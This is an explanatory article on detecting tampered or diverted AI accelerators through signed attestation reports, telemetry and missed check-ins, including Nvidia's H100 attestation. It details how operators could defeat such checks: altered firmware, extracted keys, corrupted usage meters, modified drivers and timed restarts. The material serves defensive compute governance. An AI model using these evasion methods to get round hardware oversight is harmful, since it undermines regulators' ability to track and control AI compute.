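# Detecting tampered AI chips remotely through attested reports and missed check-ins

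## What remote tamper monitoring is and what it has to detect

Remote tamper monitoring means detecting from a distance whether someone has altered or moved a computer chip, using only what the chip sends over a network or fails to send. For example, a regulator in one country might approve the export of 100,000 AI accelerators, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models, to a company in another. The company owns the building, employs the technicians and runs the network, while the regulator has nobody on site. The company may want to remove a limit that the regulator placed on the chips, or to resell some of them to a buyer who could never have got approval. The regulator is the *monitor* here, the party that receives and judges the chips' reports, though a chip maker or a treaty body could also fill this role. The company is the *operator*, the party that runs the data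 center and physically controls the chips.

The number is realistic. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers typically train the most advanced models on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that its Fleet Intelligence tool already covers over 100,000 data center GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common kind of accelerator). Customers use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits, and Nvidia will now require "neoclouds" (firms that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States to use it. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg sees the compliance overhaul as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls.

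### Why anyone would watch from a distance

The most immediate reason to monitor chips remotely is export control. The United States restricts who may buy advanced AI chips. But according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a 2024 working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, neither exporters nor Commerce Department officials had a reliable way of knowing who held the chips after export. Enforcement relied on exporters checking buyers against a blacklist. A smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to get it blacklisted.

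The same paper recounts a reported case of 2,400 chips. The smuggler created a shell company in Malaysia, ordered the chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export approval does not allow is usually called *diversion*. An inspection shows where the chips are only on the day it happens, so the smuggler could move them afterward. Moving them unnoticed would have been harder if each chip had to prove its location every week. In a fleet of 100,000, those 2,400 chips would be 2.4 percent, so a monitor who knows only that nearly all the chips are fine could miss a diversion of this size.

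Operating licences are another reason to monitor chips for tampering. Some proposals would let a chip run at full speed only while it holds an unexpired signed licence, which helps only as long as nobody has disabled the part that checks the licence. Detecting tampering is harder under agreements on AI training, because two rival states that promise to limit their training runs may have no inspector they both trust. In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose using mechanisms inside the chips in place of a trusted third party. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect the most distinctive benefits of such mechanisms to be in international governance.

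Inspectors could check the chips in person. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of 20 governance mechanisms, rates physical inspection as deployable today, but adds that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Remote reports would cover the time between visits and help inspectors decide which racks to open.

### What a signed report is made of

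*Firmware* is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its basic functions. It can also enforce limits, such as how fast the chip may exchange data with neighbouring chips. This makes firmware a sensible first target for anyone who wants a chip to misbehave while looking normal, and a sensible first thing to check for tampering.

Checking a chip's firmware or settings begins with a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. When a chip hashes its own firmware or settings at startup, the recorded result is called a *measurement*. The monitor compares this measurement with a list of *reference values*, the measurements that genuine, approved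 firmware should produce.

A hash alone does not prove what firmware a chip is running, because an operator could copy the correct value and send it from a laptop. The chip therefore has to sign the hash. A *digital signature* uses two mathematically linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. The secret key produces a signature for a particular message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature matches the key and that the message has not changed since it was signed. A chip signs its reports with a secret *attestation key*, and the signed statement of its identity and firmware is called an *attestation*. The monitor supplies a new random number, a *nonce*, for each report so that the operator cannot resend an old report.

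The monitor must also know that a given public key belongs to a real chip. The chip maker provides a *certificate*, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular chip, and the monitor checks the maker's signature with a public key it already trusts.

The *root of trust* is the part of the chip that takes the first measurement and guards the secrets, with no earlier part to check it. Ansari, drawing on an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, writes that the H100's root of trust relies on keys that the manufacturer fuses onto the GPU. A process called secure boot verifies that firmware carries a valid signature, and a protected area of the server's main processor can check the GPU's attestation reports.

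A valid signature shows that someone used the right key, but it doesn't prove that the key is still inside the chip.

### Three signals

The clearest signal is a report that fails its check because the signature is invalid, the certificate doesn't belong to a known chip, or the measurement isn't on the monitor's list. A mismatch ties the problem to one chip and often to one piece of firmware. It doesn't prove bad intent, because an operator who installs a legitimate update before the monitor has added it to the list will cause the same failure.

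A report can also pass every cryptographic test and still look odd. For example, a chip may report that it is idle while drawing full power, or two reports under one chip's identity may arrive at the same moment from different places. Such clues matter because a measurement describes the firmware that the chip loaded at startup, and it may stay correct even if someone later changes the wiring or interferes with the running program in memory. To detect that kind of tampering, the monitor has to look at *telemetry*, which is routine operating data such as temperature, power draw and errors. The security engineer Rohlf (2024) points out that modern GPUs already report calculations performed, temperature and power consumption in real time.

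The monitor also has to treat a missed *check-in*, a report or licence renewal that does not arrive by a set time, as a possible sign of tampering. Every message from the chip to the monitor passes through the operator's equipment, so the operator can always block a report, even though it cannot forge a convincing one without the key. If a missing report had no consequences, an operator with a tampered chip would unplug the network cable to avoid detection.

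O'Gara and colleagues reason similarly about timing checks on a chip's location. An operator can easily delay a chip's replies, which makes its location less certain, so they suggest that a regulator could treat the chip as being in a forbidden place whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. Treating every missed check-in as tampering in the same way would penalize honest operators, because chips die, cables fail, and some developers deliberately cut their machines off from outside networks for security. If 100,000 chips had to report daily and one in a thousand missed its deadline for an innocent reason, the monitor would face 100 missed check-ins every day even if no one cheated.

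### The operator as adversary

In remote tamper monitoring, the attacker may be the chip's own user, as O'Gara and colleagues stress, whereas most chip security protects the user from someone else. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) uses "adversary" for anyone trying to get around a mechanism on the chip, which includes companies that only want to evade a regulation as well as enemy states.

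A cautious designer gives this adversary a lot. The operator can open servers, probe connections, and disturb a chip's voltage at the instant it performs a check, a trick known as glitching. It controls the host computer, meaning the server into which the accelerator is plugged, along with the software there that passes messages to and from the chip. It controls the network as well, so it can delay, copy, reroute or discard what the chip sends. And it may have a state's budget. Ansari sorts adversaries by that last point:

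| Adversary | Realistic attacks | Standard of defence |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial company | Modified firmware, flaws in licence checks, disguised workloads | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Well-funded non-state group | Glitching; working out keys from power use or electromagnetic emissions | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Nation state | Editing circuits with an ion beam, probing opened chips, corrupting the supply chain | Make sure that an attack leaves evidence |

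Operators also differ in how much they mind being caught. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale with three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and very much want to avoid discovery. In a covertly adversarial setting, they will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not care who finds out. Remote monitoring seems most useful in the covert setting, where the chance of detection can deter an operator. It is much less useful in the open setting, where an operator can take the chips and let the reports stop. The monitoring party will know what happened but will not be able to undo it.

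The effort an attack takes per chip matters at least as much as the skill it requires. Ansari argues that laboratory attacks do not scale, since even a very capable state could not plausibly edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Rohlf adds that a flaw in firmware shared by every chip can defeat all of them with little effort, whereas if the attacker must extract a different key from each device, the work grows with the number of devices. To hide the removal of 2,400 chips by answering in their place, a smuggler would need 2,400 keys. Getting them could take 2,400 delicate laboratory jobs, or a single software bug that leaks the key from any chip of that model. The bug is probably the greater threat to monitoring. Ansari's larger worry about states also involves a flaw shared by many chips, a backdoor that someone inserts during design, packaging or manufacture and that spreads through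 a whole production run.

### What the operator might do to a chip

Attestation handles *altered firmware* best. The operator loads a version that ignores a limit or misreports what the chip is doing. Secure boot should refuse to run it, and if a flaw in secure boot lets it through, the firmware's measurement should still not match the expected value. A flaw that also let the attacker falsify the measurement would defeat both checks.

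*Disabled limits* can be harder to detect because the operator may leave the firmware alone. A licensing scheme needs a meter that counts how much work the chip has done and a throttle that slows the chip when its allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues list both as targets for tampering. A corrupted meter records too little use, and a chip with a disabled throttle doesn't slow down when it should. The firmware hash matches in either case, so the monitor's best chance of detecting the tampering is to find a mismatch between the meter's count and some other figure, such as energy consumed.

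*Extracted keys* are the worst case for a monitor. If the operator can read a chip's secret key and load it onto another chip that runs the same protocol, the second chip can impersonate the first. O'Gara and colleagues describe how an operator could use this to fake a chip's location, by leaving the second chip in place to answer every challenge while the original is used elsewhere. The monitor can't detect the swap by checking signatures, because they are genuine.

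*Removing chips* from a rack and trucking them away takes no technical skill. If the chips never reconnect, the monitor stops receiving check-ins. If they reconnect from a new location, their replies may take too long to be consistent with the old one. Removal is very hard to notice if the operator has extracted the keys first.

Remote tamper monitoring covers only chips that the monitor already knows about. Rohlf objects that such a scheme offers no protection unless every sufficiently powerful GPU carries the mechanism, because an adversary will take the easiest route to the computing power it needs. This is a fair warning to anyone hoping to limit what AI models a whole country can train, but "no protection" is too strong when the monitor only has to account for one known shipment.

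### Making tampering show

O'Gara and colleagues use *tamper-proof* only for measures that no relevant attacker has the capabilities and budget to defeat. *Tamper-resistant* measures make tampering too expensive for only some attackers. *Tamper-evident* measures let an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply, as a broken seal does, but do not prevent it.

Fully tamper-proof AI chips are a long way off. Much of the existing research concerns smart cards and other low-power devices, while an AI accelerator draws hundreds of watts, so a sealed enclosure has to release a lot of heat without giving an attacker a way in. CNAS warned in January 2024 that makers of commercial security features do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to harden them adequately. It called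 tamper-evidence a "promising and relatively feasible next step" and said it might be enough where someone can inspect the hardware from time to time. Ansari also settles on tamper-evidence as the standard, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence of cheating but have no power to switch off a reactor.

A broken seal is visible only to someone who is physically present. A monitor in another country can detect physical tampering only if the damage changes what the chip can send. One option is a *tamper-respondent* design, in which sensors in the enclosure detect an intrusion and the chip deletes its keys. Without its attestation key, the chip cannot sign a valid report, so the monitor receives either no report or one that fails verification. However, the sensors need electricity, and an attacker may cut the power first. O'Gara and colleagues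 describe an enclosure that avoids this weakness by deriving a key from small variations in how it was manufactured. Drilling through the enclosure, even with the power off, permanently prevents it from producing the correct key.

The H100 falls well short of this. According to the RAND study that Ansari quotes, its protections "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A valid report from such a chip is decent evidence about its firmware but much weaker evidence that nobody has opened it.

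### Where the idea comes from

The basic methods were invented for purposes other than AI policy. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) traces remote attestation to the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip found in many computers, and to Intel's Software Guard Extensions, which wall off a protected area inside a processor. Both let a machine prove to a distant party that it is running particular code, unmodified. Google uses a related method to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its own data centers. The IETF, the internet's main standards body, set out the general pattern in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (January 2023). An "attester" produces evidence about itself, a "verifier" appraises it, and a "relying party" uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester. For example, a bank's computer, as the relying party, might refuse to deal with a system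 that is not known to be in a good state.

Google owns the machines it checks, and the suspect is an intruder. With phones and games, the suspect is the customer. The iPhone's security hardware stops the phone's owner from installing unauthorised applications, many multiplayer games use the Trusted Platform Module to catch cheats, and console makers have long had to defend their machines against the people who buy them. Rohlf calls the version for AI chips an old solution to a new problem and compares it to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films. He grants that the iPhone's secure hardware has largely held up in recent years, but expects an adversary to invest far more in defeating an export control than anyone has spent on unlocking a phone.

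CNAS's January 2024 report described a security module that would block an AI chip from operating without valid, up-to-date firmware and, where a rule required it, a current licence. A RAND study from the same year worked on licensing, and in August Petrie and colleagues proposed a tamper-detecting enclosure around both the accelerator and a second processor that watches its traffic. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, because an earlier design that relied on firmware might fail if a sophisticated attacker broke a single part. These designs mostly aim to stop a misused chip, which is more ambitious than detecting one. In April 2026, Ansari rated remote attestation built on today's commercial hardware as a near-term prospect, but judged that a version that could withstand a state with physical possession of the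 chips still needs research and development.

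## How a chip proves what firmware it is running

Attestation starts when the chip powers on. A chip loads its firmware in stages. A small program fixed permanently in the silicon runs first and loads a second program, which loads a third, until the chip is ready for work. In the IETF's architecture, each stage hashes the next one before starting it. If the earlier stage signs that hash or stores it where later code cannot change it, a modified stage cannot hide its own hash.

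Nothing measures the first program, so the monitor has to trust the manufacturer's account of it. The IETF calls the manufacturer in this role the "endorser" and calls whoever publishes the expected measurements the "reference value provider". Nvidia fills both roles for its own GPUs. The monitor is the "verifier", and it is also the "relying party" if it decides what happens when a chip fails verification.

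### Combining the measurements

A chip can report the hash of each stage separately, or it can combine them in one register. The Trusted Platform Module combines them, and Intel's recent server processors have similar registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into such a register. It can only add a measurement, which changes the register like this:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ m)

Here R_old is the register's current value, m is the measurement of the next stage, ‖ joins the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The register returns to zero only when the machine restarts.

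A toy hash shows the effect. The hash of a file is the remainder when its bytes, written as one long number, are divided by 997. Suppose the chip loads three tiny files, and someone later changes the first byte of the main firmware from 73 to 78.

| Stage | Bytes | Measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 20 48 15 | 430 | 430 | 430 | 430 |
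| Main firmware | 73 19 46 | 148 | 441 | 298 | 591 |
| Settings | 56 00 23 | 706 | 035 | 706 | 485 |

In the second row, for example, joining 430 and 148 gives 430148, which leaves a remainder of 441. The settings file is the same in both cases, but the final register value is 485 instead of 035 because it depends on everything loaded before.

An operator could defeat this toy version by loading a fourth file with a measurement of 574, which would bring the register back to 035. This is impractical with SHA-256. The final value doesn't show which stage changed, so a machine usually also keeps a log of the separate measurements. The monitor can check that nobody has edited the log by recomputing the register value from it.

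### One exchange from start to finish

The rest of the process takes place when the monitor wants a report:

1. The monitor generates a nonce and sends it to the server that hosts the chip.
2. Software on the server passes the nonce to the chip, which signs it together with the measurements, using its attestation key.
3. The server sends back the signed report and the chip's certificates.
4. The monitor checks that each certificate carries a valid signature from the one above it, up to a root certificate that the monitor already holds.
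5. The monitor asks the manufacturer whether it has revoked any of the certificates, for example because a key has leaked.
6. The monitor checks the report's signature and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
7. The monitor compares the measurements with the reference values and applies any further rules of its own, which the IETF calls an "appraisal policy".

One of those rules should list the individual chips the monitor expects to hear from. The IETF gives the example of a company that wants to admit only its own laptops to its network, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. Similarly, an export regulator that didn't know the identities of the approved chips would accept an answer from any genuine GPU of the right model.

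### Showing that a report is fresh

The IETF describes three ways to show that a report is recent. With a nonce, the chip needs no clock, but the monitor has to contact each chip and remember what it sent. A signed timestamp lets the chip report without being asked, but many chips have no clock inside their protected area. An epoch ID is a value that a central server sends to the chips and the monitor at intervals, and that each chip includes in its reports. Epoch IDs are easy to run for a large fleet, but anyone who can delay the messages may be able to pass off an old report as a new one. Since the operator controls the network, nonces look like the safest choice here.

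Even a nonce only dates the signature. The chip may have made the measurement long before, and the IETF suggests adding the two delays together:

(time of verdict − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement) < limit

The monitor's clock measures the interval from sending a nonce to reaching a verdict, and the chip's clock measures the interval from its last firmware measurement to signing the report, so the two clocks don't have to agree. Suppose the monitor reaches its verdict five seconds after sending the nonce, but the chip last measured its firmware at a restart 30 days before signing. The intervals add up to 30 days and five seconds, so a monitor with a limit of seven days would reject the report and ask for a restart. This works only if the monitor can trust the chip to report the second interval correctly.

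### How Nvidia does it

Nvidia developed its attestation scheme for *confidential computing*, which keeps a customer's data secret from the company that runs the data center. According to Nvidia, the on-chip root of trust and measured start-up arrived with the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Red Hat (2026) wrote in May that Hopper and its successor, Blackwell, supported the confidential mode and that the Rubin generation would follow. Nvidia's release notes also list firmware versions that enable this mode on the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made for China under export rules. Some of the chips that most interest an export regulator therefore already have the parts needed for attestation.

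Nvidia publishes few details of the H100's attestation scheme, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed much of it in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the GPU and its *driver*, the program on the server that controls the GPU. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret, the device identity key, with measurements of its firmware to derive the attestation key, so different firmware at that stage would produce a different key. The device identity key then signs the attestation key's certificate.

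The full chain has five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. The driver runs on a machine the verifier does not trust, so the verifier discards the root certificate it receives and uses its own copy.

The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component. It also contains a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the GPU board. Nvidia lists the measured items as hardware configuration, VBIOS, the hardware's state during start-up, some settings that can change while the GPU runs, and low-level code that the driver loads onto the GPU. The verifier downloads the reference values from Nvidia in two signed files, one for that driver version and one for that VBIOS version. The entries in these files have generic numbered names, so a monitor can learn that record 23 is wrong but not which component it describes.

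Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results that make up a pass, including whether the nonce and signature are correct, whether the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report, whether secure boot is on, and whether debugging is off. A monitor should keep each of these results, because an expired certificate and a changed measurement require different responses.

There are three ways to get a verdict:

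- **Nvidia's cloud service.** Nvidia checks the evidence and returns a signed token, which the operator can pass to anyone. Nvidia's documentation labels this route "most secure". The service also collects the GPU's unique identity and an IP address, so Nvidia may learn roughly where the GPU is.
- **Intel Trust Authority.** Intel (2026) verifies the server's processor, forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and combines the results in one token. Each request can cover up to eight GPUs, so one round for 100,000 would take at least 12,500 requests. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel issues no token.
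- **Local verification.** Whoever runs the verifier makes the comparison on its own machine. In Intel's version, the local verifier still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia.

A monitor can receive tokens through the operator, which the IETF compares to showing a passport. Or it can collect the evidence and have it checked, which is more like an employer's background check. Either method can work if the monitor supplies the nonce and checks that the result contains it. One advantage of the background check is that the monitor keeps the raw evidence. A monitor that relies on tokens should consider whether an outage at Nvidia caused a missing token before blaming the operator.

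Revocation checks are especially important for these GPUs. In Intel's sample token for two Blackwell GPUs, the device certificates expire on December 31, 9999. If such a GPU's key leaked, a monitor that skipped the revocation check would keep accepting the GPU's certificate indefinitely.

### What a valid report proves

A report that passes every check proves that somebody used the attestation key of one particular Nvidia GPU after the monitor chose its nonce, and that the signed measurements match the values Nvidia published for the driver and VBIOS versions named in the report. If the key has never left the GPU and the root of trust works as designed, then this GPU loaded that firmware when it last started.

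Firmware can pass this check and still be out of date. The verifier looks up reference values for whichever version the report lists, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw can match unless Nvidia has withdrawn it. The monitor should therefore set a minimum version.

A match also does not show that the firmware is harmless. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the Trusted Platform Module, argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit of the code. Without that link, a hash does not protect customers if a state forces their cloud provider to install a compromised version. The group suggests audits whose results all customers can share, or publishing the software alongside a log that nobody can secretly rewrite. Either would help a treaty body, which could hardly ask a state to accept reference values on the word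 of a company based in a rival state.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that this kind of attestation certifies what code a chip is running but not where the chip is. An operator might also have stolen the key or borrowed a valid report from another machine, and each possibility needs its own check.

### Gaps between the processor and the GPU

A GPU's report reaches the monitor through the server, and the GPU and server need separate checks. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a user reports that verification still passed after they loaded a modified driver on a Hopper system, although Nvidia's "driver" reference values had suggested it would fail. A reply explains that the GPU signs measurements of the firmware the driver loads, but Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver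 directly.

The security company CENSUS reached the same conclusion when it tested an H100 with Intel's confidential computing technology, TDX, on Google Cloud. CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) warns that a malicious driver could interfere with the setup of the encrypted connection to the GPU. The Intel processor's attestation would have to cover the driver as well.

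A modified driver cannot forge the GPU's signature, and it risks a mismatch if it changes firmware that the GPU has already measured. But if the usage meter is in the driver, an operator can replace the meter and still produce a valid GPU report. It seems much better to put meters and throttles in the GPU's signed firmware.

In the CENSUS test, Intel's combined check of processor and GPU also did not work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems, so the testers had to link the two reports themselves. They put a hash of the server's certificate in the processor's report, then requested the GPU's report over a connection that used that certificate. Intel's June 2026 documentation lists the combined check as available for the H100 and B200, including at some cloud providers, so the problem may have been temporary.

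CENSUS also could not rebuild Intel's TDX module from source code to confirm that its hash was correct, and Google had not published the source code of the firmware that starts its virtual machines. Intel can also derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, so in principle it could sign a false report. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but rival governments might worry about it more.

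Two valid reports may also come from different machines. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a remedy in which the GPU's report and a fresh nonce go inside the processor's report, so that one signature covers both. According to CENSUS, the field in the processor's report that holds this data is 64 bytes, which is enough for a hash of the GPU's report but not the whole report. The software that combines the reports must still be trustworthy, so the monitor must check its measurement too.

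Even after both parts pass, the connection between them has weak points. Gu and colleagues found, and reported to Nvidia, that the H100 system encrypted the contents of commands from the driver to the GPU's control processor but left most of the surrounding data readable. An attacker on the server could alter some of that data to repeat, reorder or drop commands. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), newer systems with several Blackwell GPUs also encrypt the links between the GPUs, and each GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds.

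### What happens after start-up

A chip may run for months between restarts, and a daily report may do little more than sign the same start-up measurements again. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Nvidia employees, describes existing GPU attestation as static and limited to the moment when code loads. Nvidia's list of measured items does include some settings that can change later, so a fresh report might reveal a changed setting, but it would not reveal that an attacker had taken control of unmodified code.

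Such an attack can begin with a *buffer overflow*, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. On an Nvidia GPU, the excess data may overwrite the address the program should return to after finishing a function. The attacker can then make the GPU run existing pieces of code in an order their author never intended. The code itself is unchanged, so its hash is still correct. Earlier researchers demonstrated this against programs running on a GPU, not against the firmware that enforces a limit. But a start-up measurement would also miss an attack that exploited a similar bug in that firmware.

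*WarpGuard* tries to detect these attacks by recording the path a program takes through its code and comparing it with a map of permitted paths. Recording each of the thousands of threads that a GPU runs at once would produce far too much data, so the system keeps one record for each group of 32 threads that execute instructions together. It also checks which GPU program the server launched and with what settings. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices, it detected the attacks with moderate slowdowns.

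*WarpGuard* assumes that nobody has tampered with the operating system, the driver or the recording software. This is reasonable for a robot whose owner wants to keep intruders out, but the operator of a monitored data center controls all three and could falsify the record. The method would therefore need protected hardware before a regulator could rely on it. A cruder option is to require regular restarts, which force the chip to measure its firmware again but interrupt its work.

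### Measurements on a schedule

Another partial remedy is for the chip to keep measuring itself while it runs. Carpent, Rattanavipanon and Tsudik (2017), in *ERASMUS*, designed a protocol of this kind for small unattended devices. The device measures its memory at set times and stores the results, and the monitor collects them later. Each record has three parts:

M_t = ⟨t, H(mem_t), MAC_K(t, H(mem_t))⟩

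The first is the time t, the second is a hash of the memory at that time, and the third is a *message authentication code*, a tag that can be computed only with the secret key K. In the basic version, the monitor holds a copy of K. The device could use a digital signature instead. This takes more computation but would suit chip monitoring better, because the monitor would not have to store every chip's secret key.

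The protocol sets the time between measurements, T_M, separately from the time between collections, T_C. A shorter T_M leaves less time for tampering to come and go unnoticed, and the monitor can detect tampering sooner if T_C is also short. The monitor collects T_C/T_M records each time, rounded up, to receive every record once. With hourly measurements and daily collection, that would be 24 records per chip, or 2.4 million a day for a fleet of 100,000. The device needs enough storage to hold its records until the next collection.

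The chip can store the records in unprotected memory. Malicious software can delete or alter them but cannot forge new ones without K, so a missing or damaged record is evidence of tampering. A chip could also hold its records during a network outage and deliver them afterward.

An attacker who knows the schedule can restore the original firmware just before each measurement. Carpent and colleagues therefore suggest measuring at irregular intervals that only the protected part of the device can predict. Suppose a chip measures itself at one random moment in every hour, and an operator runs altered firmware for six minutes of each hour. The operator has a 90 percent chance of escaping detection in any one hour, but only about an 8 percent chance of escaping for a whole day. Someone who wants to remove a limit for a month-long training run would be very unlikely to escape detection.

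The time required was modest on the devices tested, though it grew with the amount of memory. A board with a 1 GHz processor took about 286 milliseconds to measure 10 megabytes, and only 0.015 milliseconds to prepare and send stored records. A much slower 8 MHz device took seven seconds to measure 10 kilobytes. Carpent and colleagues considered letting urgent work interrupt a measurement, but malicious software could then interrupt every measurement and claim that its work was urgent.

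The protocol was not tested on AI accelerators, and some of it would have to change. Most of an accelerator's memory holds model weights and data that change constantly and have no reference value, so the chip could usefully measure only its firmware and fixed settings. Scheduled measurements would catch firmware that someone had replaced in memory, but they could still miss an attack that misuses the original code.

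The protocol also needs a clock that the attacker cannot reset. Otherwise, they could delete the record made during the tampering, set the clock back and have the device make a clean record in its place. Carpent and colleagues block software from changing the clock but do not claim to stop someone with physical access, such as a data center operator.

### Why altered circuits can go unnoticed

Measuring the firmware more often does not reveal changes to the hardware. An operator can cut the wire that carries a throttle signal, or feed a false reading to a power sensor, without changing the firmware's bytes. Altering the root of trust may be worse, because the chip could then run modified firmware and sign the correct hash from a stored copy.

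According to CENSUS, Nvidia's measurements cover the chip's fuses, tiny links that permanently store some of its settings. A report might therefore show that someone had changed one of those settings, but it would still rely on the chip's own circuits to read the fuses correctly.

Gu and colleagues exclude opening the chip package and probing its internal connections from the threat model for Nvidia's confidential computing. Rezabek and colleagues note that such commercial systems also exclude active hardware tampering, such as inserting a device between a processor and its memory. A monitor has to rely on telemetry or in-person inspection to find altered circuits.

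## Choosing what else a chip should report: sensors, usage counters and location

Telemetry can expose some tampering that firmware measurements miss, but only if the operator cannot alter it before it reaches the monitor. With today's GPUs, the operator usually can, because software on the server reads the GPU's temperature, power draw and load through the driver and relays them. Nvidia's attestation does not check the driver directly, so an operator could change a reading of 600 watts to 60 and still send a valid firmware report alongside it. Nvidia's signed measurements cover firmware, settings and the hardware's state at start-up, but not temperatures or usage totals.

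The chip could fix this by putting its readings in the same signed report as its firmware measurements and the monitor's nonce. The hardware for this may already exist. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Part II*, the technical volume of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small cores for internal management, some with access to everything in the GPU. Nvidia could probably update the cores' firmware to sign sensor readings. Outsiders would need Nvidia's help, because secure boot accepts only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

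A signature protects a reading only from the moment the chip signs it. If someone has rewired the power sensor, the chip will sign a false figure. Collecting readings that depend on different parts of the machine helps, because an attacker then has to falsify all of them consistently. But every extra reading reveals something about the operator's work, so a monitor should have a reason for each one.

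### Restarts and running time

A daily attestation describes only the most recent start-up. An operator could run altered firmware overnight, restart the chip with the approved version in the morning, and pass the check. A signed count of restarts would show that the chip had started more often than the monitor knew.

This requires a *monotonic counter*, which can go up but not down and keeps its value when the power is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a chip could burn one tiny fuse each time the number goes up. This method is practical only for a number that rises slowly, as a restart count should.

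Counting calculations is harder, because the total rises constantly. Flash memory keeps its contents without power, but is slow to write and wears out with repeated writing. If the chip saved its total once an hour, an operator could cut the power after 59 minutes and erase that work from the record. O'Gara and colleagues propose a capacitor that stores enough energy for one last save. They also mention rounding the total up each time the chip starts. If the chip added an hour's maximum work each time, about 7 × 10¹⁸ eight-bit operations on an H100, cutting the power could not hide any work, but the total would overstate how much work honest operators' chips had done.

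Time since the last restart is easier to record, and modern GPUs already track many similar simple measures. Neither field is very sensitive, although a pattern of restarts may show when the operator does maintenance or starts a new job.

### Usage on a single chip

GPUs already have *performance counters*, which record events such as calculations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Programmers use them to find out why their code is slow. The user can control and reset these counters, so they are nearly useless as evidence against that user. O'Gara and colleagues call the tamper-resistant equivalent a *secure meter*. Only an authorised event, such as a licence renewal, could reset it.

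Usage meters can track several kinds of work. Heavy use of the arithmetic units suggests the matrix multiplications that AI depends on, while heavy traffic between chips suggests that many of them are working on one model. O'Gara and colleagues cite an argument by James Petrie that clock cycles are a good choice if a chip can meter only one thing, because they are relatively easy to track and hard to tamper with. But the clock keeps running when a chip is doing very little, so a cycle count gives an upper limit on the work done and may greatly overstate it.

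A monitor could also test how busy a chip is by timing tasks on it, without trusting its counters or firmware. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes such tasks, including matrix multiplications and a check that data is in the GPU's own memory. They take a different amount of time when the chip is also doing other work. However, the operator could run the tests on a spare GPU unless something ties the results to a particular chip.

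Usage is among the more sensitive fields. Hourly totals for a whole fleet could show a competitor when a company began a large training run and how big it was. A monitor that only enforces a usage limit could ask for less, perhaps a signed statement that the total is still below the limit.

### Usage across many chips

Rules on AI training often depend on the total number of operations used to train a model, not the number any one chip performed. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer that claims to be running several separate jobs that are really parts of one large run. Adding up the usage counters of every chip in a building would overstate the size of jobs that really are separate, but accepting the developer's own division of the work into jobs would let it hide the large run.

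Their solution is to attach a record of past work to the data itself. A component called an *interlock* sits on the only path into and out of each accelerator, or small group of accelerators. The process has four steps:

1. Each accelerator is switched off and on again, which clears any stored data.
2. Its interlock creates a new session identifier and sets that session's operation count to zero.
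3. Whenever the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock attaches its whole log, which lists every session that could have contributed to the data and the operations each has performed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any sessions it has not seen. For sessions already in its log, it keeps the higher of the two counts.

In symbols, for each session s:

F(s) = max(F_own(s), F_received(s)), and total = Σ F(s)

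Here F_own(s) is the count already in the interlock's log and F_received(s) is the count that arrived with the data.

Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each interlock kept only a running total, B would report 3,000, and A would add this to its own 2,000 to get 5,000. With separate entries, A can distinguish its own 2,000 operations from B's 1,000, so it adds only B's and gets the correct total of 3,000.

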